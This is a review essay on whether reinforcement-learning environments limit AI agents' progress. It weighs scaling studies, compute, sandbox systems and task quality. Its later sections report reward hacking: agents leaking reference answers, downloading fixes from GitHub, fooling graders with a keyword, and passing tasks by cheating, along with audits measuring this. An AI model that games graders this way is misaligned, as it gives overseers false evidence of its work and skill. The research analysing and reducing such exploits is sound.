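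They attribute this to some synthetic data being checked more strictly than the rest. A synthetic environment is a program, so running it exposes many errors. The main check on a synthetic task is whether a grader can score it. A synthetic rollout comes from the model itself, so training on it reinforces the model's existing habits, including bad ones.

The ratios come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one subject, mathematics, with one generation method for each kind of data. "Real" also seems to be a loose term here, because He and colleagues got the 256 mathematics environments by removing duplicates from 2,048 generator outputs, and the training problems were synthetic too. The ratio of 9.4 may therefore partly compare one kind of generated environment with another.

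### Spending ten times the computing power

He and colleagues use these results to calculate how to divide a computing budget. As computing power C grows, the number of environments should grow as C^0.34, the number of tasks as C^0.27, the model's size as C^0.26 and the rollouts per pairing as C^0.13. With ten times the computing power, a developer would use 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, a model 1.8 times as large and 1.35 times as many rollouts per pairing, which multiply to the tenfold increase.

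The recipe, fitted to smaller models and budgets, predicted that a 14-billion-parameter model would reach a success rate of 51.7%. The model reached 51.3%. With the same budget, putting nearly everything into extra rollouts gave 42.9%, and treating all three kinds of data as interchangeable gave 47.3%.

Barnett and colleagues assumed in their estimate that a thousand times more computing power would require a thousand times more tasks. If the recipe held over that range, the developer would need only about 6.5 times as many tasks and 10.5 times as many environments. Larger models and more rollouts would use the rest of the added computing power. Nobody has tested the recipe that far, and the largest budget in the study was 32 times the smallest.

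The recommended balance between environments and tasks can change with their prices. The recipe assumes that a synthetic environment costs $4.10 and a synthetic task 18 cents. When He and colleagues included the full costs of software repair, where graders are slow and 19% of rollouts fail, the recommended growth of environments and tasks became nearly equal. They also argue that tasks are better value than structural variants, because the exponents are similar and a task costs 23 times less. This comparison is doubtful because an exponent describes the effect of percentage growth, and pools usually hold far more tasks than environments. Doubling 256 environments would cost about $1,050, while doubling 10,240 tasks would cost about $1,840.

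They calculate that buying new worlds is the best use of money up to about $40 per world. They acknowledge that a repository with a working harness and grader plausibly costs more. It almost certainly does, because Pan and colleagues spent 200 hours on 11 repositories, or about 18 hours each. A high return on doubling the number of worlds therefore doesn't show that worlds give the highest return per dollar.

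### More kinds of problem on a fixed budget

Two other controlled studies also found benefits from more environments, although both use the word for something simpler than a software world.

Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, built 400 environments by hand. Each is a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding an integral, and another program checks the answers. The model writes an answer and doesn't act on any changing state, so each environment is closer to a family of tasks. Zeng and colleagues set 50 environments aside for testing and trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on pools of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others. Each larger pool contained the smaller ones, and the training setup was the same for every pool. Every model did better on the 50 test environments when it had trained on a larger pool.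 Even one environment could generate endless problems, so the improvement came from variety and not from the amount of data.

A second experiment started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 chip-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 chip-hours, compared with 0.49 points from 3,600 more chip-hours on the old problems. This comparison is less clean than the one between nested pools, because the model had nearly exhausted the old problems while the new ones were fresh. The new environments also became harder whenever the model got 90% of their hardest current problems right. In a separate comparison on 256 environments, models learned less when the difficulty stayed in a fixed range, so this adjustment probably accounts for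 some of the 3.37-point gain.

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, asked how to divide a fixed number of programming problems. They first trained Qwen3-8B on 25,000 real coding problems and then on 81,000. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the extra 56,000 problems did not bring a proportional gain.

They then compared two sets of 20,000 synthetic problems. In the first, every problem required writing a function from a description and examples. The second had 5,000 of those and 5,000 of each of three other kinds, which required predicting a function's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, or finding an input that makes a test fail. The mixed set gave better results on mathematics, which neither set covered. On a programming benchmark, the model trained on the mixed set was slightly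 less likely to succeed on a single attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts.

This looks like a real trade-off, because the programming benchmark tests function writing and the mixed set had only a quarter as many function-writing problems. Training on one narrow job may work better for a developer that cares only about that job, but variety helps skills carry over to other tasks.

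### Do the returns diminish?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ENVFACTORY*, built 85 environments where agents use tools from services such as shops, travel sites and office programs. They trained models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 50, 75 and 85 environments, using supervised training followed by reinforcement learning. Scores on a test of multi-turn tool use rose with each increase, but more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85. Xu and colleagues suggest that the later additions overlapped with earlier ones.

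The first step, though, added 25 environments and the second only 10. Even if every environment helped equally, the first step should bring 2.5 times the gain of the second. If every doubling added the same gain, as is roughly true for a small exponent, the first step should bring a little over three times the gain. The curve is therefore what one would expect without any special overlap.

Their comparison with other groups' models gives a different reason not to rely on counts. Xu and colleagues averaged scores over four benchmarks for versions of Qwen3-8B trained on different collections:

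| Training collection | Environments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 29.2 |
| Agent World Model | 526 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 32.7 |
| ENVFACTORY | 85 | 33.4 |

The largest collection left the model slightly worse than before, and the smallest gave the best result. The groups also used different tasks and training methods, so the table can't isolate the effect of the number of environments. It does show that other differences between collections can outweigh a sixfold difference in size.

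Diminishing returns also appear outside language models. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that, on simple control problems, going from one training variation to 1,000 roughly halved the performance gap on a new set of problems. A survey, *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), lists the shrinking benefit of simply adding more varied environments as a key challenge for the field.

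### When more environments don't help

The clearest contrary result comes from agents that see their environment as images. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 such environments and trained models on increasing numbers of them with a fixed amount of computing power. Performance rose and fell as the number increased. They then selected 30 environments that called for different abilities and whose training updates did not pull the model's weights in opposite directions. Models trained on these 30 did much better on held-out environments than models trained on all 200.

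| Training pool | Gain over the original model, 4 billion parameters | Gain, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 selected environments | 40.3% | 47.1% |
| All 200 environments | 7.5% | 15.9% |
| 30 randomly chosen environments | 2.2% | 6.2% |

Zhu and colleagues stress the first two rows. The last two are a better test of number alone, because neither pool was selected for usefulness. There, the larger pool did better at both model sizes. Adding environments helped, but choosing them well helped several times as much. Avoiding conflict was a large part of choosing well. When Zhu and colleagues dropped that criterion, the gain at 4 billion parameters fell from 40.3% to 2.8%.

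Conflict between environments seems to be worse with images than with text. Zhu and colleagues compared models trained on one environment each with a single model trained on the whole mixture. Mixing lowered the average score by 10.7% when the environments appeared as images, but by only 1.3% when they appeared as text. An agent that works from screenshots may therefore be harder to train on a large mixed pool than one that uses a command line. Large pools were also at a disadvantage because the training budget was fixed. Each environment received less training, and the researchers acknowledge that some may not have had enough.

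Training on a narrow set of environments can also do harm. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that training on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. *Gym-V* suggests that the model learned cautious habits that work in FrozenLake but fail in 2048.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* that agents that work in a command-line terminal could improve more by training on fewer environments. They took the environments from *Tmax* and removed any that showed signs of faulty graders or instructions, or that a strong model could not solve in two attempts, which left fewer than 30%. For models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gains from training on this subset were on average 106% larger than those from the full set on one terminal benchmark and 30% larger on another.

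Yao and colleagues also tested whether variety matters. They sorted their filtered environments into eight domains, such as debugging, security and data processing, then trained the model on fewer domains. Cutting the domains from eight to four did not lower overall performance on held-out tasks, and the model did not do significantly worse even in the domains left out of training. With only two domains and about 800 environments, performance fell but stayed well above its level before reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly teaches general habits, such as not repeating a failed command, while the model already has most of the specific skills from earlier training.

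This finding conflicts with He and colleagues' results less than it first appears to. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, the terminal environments are closer to tasks than to separate environments. He and colleagues' larger gains came from repositories and apps that the model had never seen. The finding still weakens the idea that every new subject area needs its own environments.

Some results suggest that making environments richer can substitute for adding more of them. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that skills learned in one detailed business simulation carried over to other settings, and credits the simulation's realism and mix of tasks. In *CompoWorld* (2026), a model trained to imitate 1,000 rollouts from isolated environments scored slightly lower than before training on two benchmarks. When it was trained on 1,000 rollouts from the same number of environments joined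 into larger ones, it scored 17.5 instead of 9.6 on a banking benchmark and 33.3 instead of 12.8 on an office-automation benchmark. That experiment used only supervised training, so reinforcement learning might give a different result.

### From small models to frontier models

None of these studies trained a model near the frontier. When He and colleagues tested different numbers of environments, their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the largest in any of the other comparisons had 35 billion. The largest compute budget in He and colleagues' recipe was about 8 × 10^19 operations, while Barnett and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025, used roughly 8,000 times as many for reinforcement learning.

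Model size could raise or lower the benefit of adding environments. A frontier model has been trained on so much code that another repository may add little, or it may learn more from each repository than a small model can. Within the narrow range of model sizes that He and colleagues tested, the environment exponent for mathematics rose slightly, from 0.38 at 4 billion parameters to 0.41 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 14 billion. These differences are within the margin of error, but they don't suggest that larger models benefit less from variety.

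Another reason for caution is that the tasks were short. Rollouts averaged 3.4 steps in the mathematics test and about 18 in software repair. Developers now want agents that work for hours, and on tasks that long, planning and recovering from mistakes may account for more of the difficulty than adapting to unfamiliar software.

Even if the exponents carried over exactly, they would not show whether frontier developers lack environments. An exponent gives the fraction by which one term in the loss falls when the number of environments grows by a given percentage, and that term keeps shrinking. Under He and colleagues' formula, which has an exponent of 0.41, going from 8 environments to 16 lowers the loss by about 0.36, and going from 256 to 512 lowers it by 0.086. Going from 4,096 to 8,192 lowers it by 0.028, which would raise a success rate of 50% to about 51.4%. A developer with a few dozen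 distinct environments would therefore gain a great deal from more, while one with thousands might gain little from each additional one.

Other inputs also have a large effect in the same formula. At 256 environments, doubling model size from 8 to 16 billion parameters would lower the loss by 0.086, as much as doubling the number of environments would.

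## Could something else be the limit?

Besides environments, the main possible limits on agents are computing power, the training algorithm, the pretrained model that reinforcement learning starts from, and the systems that run rollouts.

### More computing power on the same problems

If environments are the single limit, progress should stop when a developer adds computing power and nothing else. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, came close to running that test. They took a model with 8 billion parameters and about 53,000 mathematics problems, set aside 1,000 of the problems to measure progress, and trained on the rest for up to 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). More computing power meant more passes through the same problems. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

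gain in pass rate = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power used, C_mid is the amount of computing power that brings half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, close to one of the fitted values, using twice C_mid brings 80% of the possible gain, four times brings 94% and eight times brings 98%.

The curve does flatten, but only late in training. In the largest run, results were still improving after 50,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted up to that point correctly predicted the rest of the run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only at a late stage, which takes more computing power than most training runs have. Before then, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same improvement. A developer with a fixed pool of problems can therefore keep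 improving a model for quite a while by adding computing power, which counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim.

The evidence comes mostly from mathematics, not from agents acting in software. The 1,000 test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve is weak evidence of how an agent would handle unfamiliar software.

### Raising the ceiling without new tasks

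A developer whose model stops improving might blame its tasks when the training method is at fault. Khatri and colleagues raised the estimated ceiling on their model's pass rate several times without adding any problems. The chips that generated text and the chips that updated the model computed slightly different probabilities for each token, and calculating the model's final layer more precisely reduced the mismatch. This alone raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A different loss function, the formula that turns scores into weight changes, also raised it by a large margin. So did dropping problems once the model solved them at least 90% of the time.

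These gains are not simply additive. After combining the best choices into one recipe, Khatri and colleagues reversed them one at a time, and most reversals barely changed the ceiling. A developer with a sound recipe probably has much less to gain from such fixes than one with a poor recipe. Rivals can also easily copy published fixes, so an algorithm is unlikely to remain the main limit for long once someone has described a better one.

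The starting model made a larger difference. Khatri and colleagues repeated the training with Llama 4 Scout, a bigger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It needed one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to overtake the 8-billion-parameter model.

Pretraining may also matter most for abilities that are hard to grade. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt observes that models' taste and judgement (making sensible choices when the right one isn't obvious) improve much more slowly than their ability to carry out long tasks. One explanation he considers is that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and transfers poorly between fields. If so, a developer can build environments to improve its model's judgement in one field, such as database design, or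 wait for a better pretrained model, which should improve judgement in every field. Greenblatt guesses that pretraining progress is two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

### One bit per attempt

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning inherently makes poor use of computing power. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much information a model gets from each kind of training. In pretraining, the model guesses a token and then sees the right one, which provides about 3 bits of information late in training. A pass-or-fail grader provides at most 1 bit for a whole rollout. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a rollout of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 bits per token for a rollout of a million. Ord puts the loss of efficiency at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

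A pass-or-fail result carries a full bit of information only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2%, it carries 0.14 bits on average, because failure is nearly certain. Ord's argument is therefore partly a case for better tasks, since tasks of suitable difficulty give the model about seven times as much to learn from the same number of rollouts, and partial credit can add more.

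Ord adds that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that one bit about whether it succeeded may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a web comment. The argument has another gap, because a constant penalty, however large, makes every improvement harder to get by the same factor and so doesn't make later improvements harder relative to earlier ones. The returns shrink faster only if the penalty grows, which it does as attempts get longer.

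Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines actual returns using charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning models. Raising a model's score on competition mathematics from 20% to 80% took about 100 times more computing power when it answered questions, or about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning during training. Developers could afford that much more training because they had started with so little. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point and had perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase left.

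If Ord is right, computing power becomes the limit, and better environments help mainly by getting more out of each rollout. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the scaling data is thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. OpenAI may also have improved its tasks between o1 and its successor o3, in which case some of the gain that Ord attributes to computing power came from the tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) also predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared in the public models that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues assessed in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

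### Doubts about the method and the simulators

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that he was optimistic about environments but pessimistic about reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that October, he raised the same problem as Golubev and colleagues, that training also reinforces the wrong turns in a successful attempt. But in his review of 2025, which Barber and Denain quote, he says that models trained on checkable tasks in many environments develop strategies that look like reasoning. On Karpathy's view, a better algorithm could get far more out of existing environments.

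Richard Sutton has doubts about simulated experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating what it has learned. An agent trained in a thousand simulated offices would still meet situations that no simulator contained, and buying a thousand more wouldn't solve the problem. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the opposite argument.

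The objection is weakest for programming, because a sandbox containing a real repository runs the same code as a programmer's computer, so there is little to simulate. It is stronger for work that depends on customers or colleagues, whose behaviour the environment's builder has to invent.

### Three million sandboxes a day

Even good environments are useless if a developer can't run enough of them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes the system that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes. One unit of about 160 servers handles about 3 million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at once. A single job may request 32,000 together. In one week of early 2026, the system served more than 150,000 task workspaces, each holding a task's code and the software it depends on. These workspaces and their underlying operating-system files took up over 130 terabytes, far more than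 one server can store.

DeepSeek makes this affordable by relying on how little each sandbox does. About 90% of sandboxes use at most 5% of the processor capacity they request, because they spend most of their time waiting for the model. One server can therefore hold up to 3,200 of the lighter kind. In samples, agents read only 4 to 13% of the files in a sandbox's image, so the system fetches files only when an agent needs them. Copying whole images in advance made one test take 1.7 times as long.

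The number of workspaces also indicates that DeepSeek isn't short of tasks. By Zhang and colleagues' standard, though, many of these workspaces are closer to tasks than to environments, and the number doesn't measure their quality.

At Amazon, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, measured how much such a system delays training. Their service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs of coding agents. In most of those runs, the chips that update the model spent 65 to 78% of their time waiting for finished rollouts. Yan and colleagues traced what the chips were waiting for, using some of those runs and several controlled experiments:

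| Cause of the wait | Share of the updating chips' time |
|---|---|
| Getting a sandbox for the agent | At most 0.9% |
| Getting a new sandbox for the grader | 4.5–6.8% |
| Running one set of tests | 8–11% |
| Running two sets of tests | 38% |

Generating the agent's text probably took up much of the remaining wait. In a sample of rollouts, sandboxes spent 74 to 91% of their lifetime waiting for the model's next action. More chips for generating text would shorten that wait, but faster sandboxes would barely affect it. Preparing grading sandboxes in advance cut the typical delay from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but Yan and colleagues could not show that it made training faster after the first step.

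Sandboxes also cost little, only 1.7 to 4.0% as much as the AI chips. Reliability was the harder problem. In one group of 39 runs, only 69.5% of attempts to start an agent obtained a sandbox, mainly because 12 of the runs hit faults in shared services and kept retrying. Sandbox settings can even change a score. When Yan and colleagues ran 500 known correct fixes under different conditions, such as with and without internet access, 15 received inconsistent verdicts. Companies have to solve these problems to train agents at scale, but making sandboxes even faster after that gains them little.

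### What a small budget can hide

Companies spend far more on computing power than on environments. Barber and Denain compare the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments over a year with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. The figures are for different companies, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

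Environments can be scarce and essential even if they account for a small share of a developer's spending. If a developer devotes a quarter of a $19 billion computing budget to reinforcement learning, and training on each task uses $2,400 of computing, as Mechanize estimates, it needs about 2 million tasks. At $500 each, the tasks cost about $1 billion, or 5% of the computing budget. Without them, the developer couldn't use the $4.75 billion of computing it set aside for reinforcement learning.

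Now suppose the developer wants 4 million tasks of that quality but its suppliers can make only 2 million. If the price stays the same, the developer still spends $1 billion. So you can't tell from total spending whether a developer has all the tasks it wants or only half. Prices would be more informative, since a rising price for tasks of the same quality would suggest a shortage.

Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thinks an AI company could reasonably spend 5% of its budget on environments, which could easily come to $1 billion. That would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. He estimates that the computing for training on a hard coding task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. He considers it reasonable to spend a similar amount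 on the environment itself, so he concludes that companies can afford careful work on each one.

If funding were the only constraint, a shortage of environments would soon end. Moving 1% of a $19 billion computing budget into environments would free $190 million, enough to raise a $1 billion environment budget by 19%. A lasting shortage therefore has to come from something that takes time to obtain even with enough funding. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is not very hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Computing power is also slow to expand, because new data centres and power supplies take a long time to build.

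### Are better environments already part of the trend?

Greenblatt thinks better environments are unlikely to cause a jump in AI progress, though some people expect one because they believe AI companies have so far trained on poor environments. Steady progress in AI is the sum of many advances, and the people working on each one can see it as big enough to break the trend. He expects that better environments already drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. If so, progress needs further improvements in environments to stay on trend. He still expected environment quality to matter a great deal, though probably not more than any other factor.

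Greenblatt answers four objections:

- *Companies have only just started to take environments seriously.* The extra effort has to come from other work, he replies, and that work was probably almost as useful.
- *AI models will soon be able to build good environments themselves.* He expects their help to grow gradually, with no sudden threshold.
- *Companies are botching their training runs and will soon stop.* They will always botch their largest runs to some extent, because each is on a new scale. Even a fourfold gain in effective computing power would be worth only about half a year of progress.
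- *OpenAI has found a much better way to check answers, as its gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad suggests.* He guesses that this would bring less than three months' worth of progress in coding agents.

The argument depends mostly on the first reply, which assumes that companies were already dividing their effort sensibly. Greenblatt accepts that progress would be faster than the trend if environments turned out to be a much better use of resources than the alternatives, but he saw little public evidence that they were.

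Greenblatt's September 2025 forecast of steady progress has turned out too low. Progress is usually measured by a model's time horizon, as estimated by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A time horizon of two hours means that the model completes half of the software tasks that would take a human expert two hours. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, with no very large jump. By April 2026, several new models had exceeded Greenblatt's expectations, and he now expected faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two forecasters also shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

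These differences add up quickly. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the best measured time horizon in early 2026 was about five hours. Over a year, that would grow to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months and to 40 hours if it doubled every four. The measurements are shaky, however, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

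Faster progress doesn't prove Greenblatt wrong about environments. He expected progress to speed up partly because of a large increase in training compute, probably mostly for pretraining.

### What the companies credit

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI systems that help with AI research are another cause of faster progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing AI research, and observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

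In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as its best earlier sustained rate, and the automation of research, not extra computing power or other inputs, to be a plausible cause. If environments were the only limit at Anthropic, progress should not double unless their supply also grew. The supply may well have grown, since AI can help build environments. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

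Google gave a different account that month. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". The model had scored above the trend on Google's internal index of capabilities, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). At the end of November, however, DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported that the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Environments could still matter under either explanation, because organisational investment can pay for teams that build them and AI systems can write much of their code.

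## Is the shortage one of quality?

A narrower version of the bottleneck claim is that environments are plentiful but sound ones are scarce. DeepSeek's system served more than 150,000 task workspaces in one week, which supports the claim that environments are plentiful. As for soundness, a researcher at an AI company told Barber and Denain that everyone who clones websites ends up with "a buggy website which isn't useful". Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* goes further and argues that AI companies want good tasks, and that environments are only a way to deliver them. Chakra Labs sells tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

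*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for soundness. The grader should pass any work that does what the instruction asks and fail everything else. Builders who turn GitHub bug reports into tasks usually check only that the original fix passes the tests and the unrepaired code fails them. Tests that meet this standard can still accept wrong fixes or reject other correct ones.

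### How environments go wrong

Some graders accept wrong work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined patches that had passed their tests and gone into public training data. One patch loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have, and another dropped security checks from a login service. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) investigates a weakness in graders for office software, which can miss side effects. For example, an agent might book the right meeting but delete another one, and still pass.

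Other graders reject correct work. In one task from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the tests call a function by a name that the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix fails if it gives the function any other name. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task whose tests preserve an old bug. They require an "is not one of" operator to behave like "is one of", so a correct program fails.

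An environment can also leak the answer. If the builder of a coding task leaves later commits (saved changes) in the repository's history, the agent can look up the fix. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) report that 60 of the 147 environments they used to train a model leaked some form of the reference answer, most often through the feedback they gave the agent. When one leak was closed, agents often turned to another. After the developers removed later commits from one collection, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. During training, Zarov and colleagues made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories.

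Bugs and missing information can make a task impossible. For example, a cloned rental site might list a flat that its booking page can't find, so the agent has no way to book it. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that 12.4% of the tasks marked feasible in a set of unrepaired synthetic websites were infeasible. Such tasks waste rollouts, but they don't teach the model anything false.

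A harness that breaks during a rollout can do more harm. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, complains mainly about this. In one example, a simulated customer database returns data that is minutes old. A sales agent makes sensible decisions from it, gets a low score and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In other cases, data left over from one rollout affects the next, or a slow request returns a default value without reporting an error. Auriel W would rather have the harness stop with an error so that trainers can discard the rollout, and says that if the environment causes more than 5% of rollouts to fail, the harness needs fixing before the model does.

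Even 5% is a lot under GRPO, because about a third of groups of eight would contain at least one broken rollout. Suppose a model would pass a task all eight times, but one rollout crashes and scores 0. The seven successes get an advantage of +0.38 each and the crashed rollout gets −2.65, so training strongly discourages whatever the model did in it. Crashes are much rarer in some coding collections. *SWE-Next* (2026) attributes only 2.4% of its failed rollouts to unresolved faults in the environment or harness.

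### When exploits earn most of the reward

A loophole in a grader does the most damage on hard tasks. If 2% of a model's rollouts solve a task and 6% exploit its grader, exploits make up 75% of the rewarded rollouts, and training reinforces the exploit three times as often as the solution. If the model solved the task half the time and still exploited the grader 6% of the time, exploits would make up only 11% of the rewarded rollouts.

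The effect also depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that this matters more than how often the grader errs. They summarise a grader's accuracy as:

J = 1 − share of wrong work accepted − share of right work rejected

Random grading errors multiply the training signal by J. In the example, the grader accepts 6 of the 98 wrong rollouts, so J is about 0.94. If it accepted those six by chance, wrong rollouts would earn 0.06 on average, which is below the overall average of 0.08, so training would still steer the model away from wrong work. But if all six used the same trick, that trick would earn full reward every time, and the model would learn to use it more.

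The experiments that Gupta and Joshi review fit this account. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and their model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% under correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when they reversed 30%. Egashira and colleagues gave a model a grader that it could fool with the word "python", and its true success rate fell from 86% to under 1%. Loose tests can be fairly harmless if the model doesn't learn to exploit them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), loose tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2.

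More computing power can't make up for a sufficiently bad grader. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), extra training will leave the model unchanged if the grader's J is zero and make it worse if J is negative.

Better supervision can lead agents to cheat less and solve more tasks honestly. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba filtered out poor tasks and monitored how agents reached their answers. Across three coding benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The total pass rate fell from 69% to 61%, so anyone looking only at the grader's scores would have thought the model had become worse.

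### What auditors have found

Expert review doesn't guarantee sound tasks. Three software developers checked each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, one task's tests covered three bugs, though its description covered only one of them.

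The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in the audit. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Models sometimes passed the flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's later release notes to supply a detail missing from the instruction.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). The two figures are closer than they look, because only 212 of those 480 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, had faulty instructions or tests. In another 247, the main fault was in the grading scripts or the container, and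 the remaining 21 had miscellaneous problems. Rajan later got an AI model to exploit 23 of 100 repaired tasks, so the repairs did not close every loophole.

Training collections generally get less checking than benchmarks. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym by having two AI models compare each test with the bug report. When either model suspected a test was unfair, coding agents wrote other reasonable fixes and ran the test on them. Rajan compared rewarded patches from two more collections with the official fixes. For *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), researchers told three frontier models to pass command-line tasks without solving them.

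| Collection | Fault counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Tasks whose tests reject a correct fix | 55% |
| SWE-Gym, audited tasks | Passing patches that break existing behaviour | 26% |
| SWE-smith | Rewarded patches that are wrong fixes | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | Rewarded patches that are wrong fixes | 5.4% |
| Five sets of terminal tasks | Tasks that a model can pass by cheating | 22% |

The rates measure different things. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed on a case described in the bug report, whereas Zhang, Xu and colleagues counted damage to any existing behaviour. The 22% is the share of tasks a model can exploit when told to, which is probably more than it would exploit in ordinary training. All five rates come from public collections, so private collections could be better or worse.

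### Hard tasks are more often broken

In a sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks their model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. One reason for the gap is that even a better model can't solve a task if the tests reject correct fixes.

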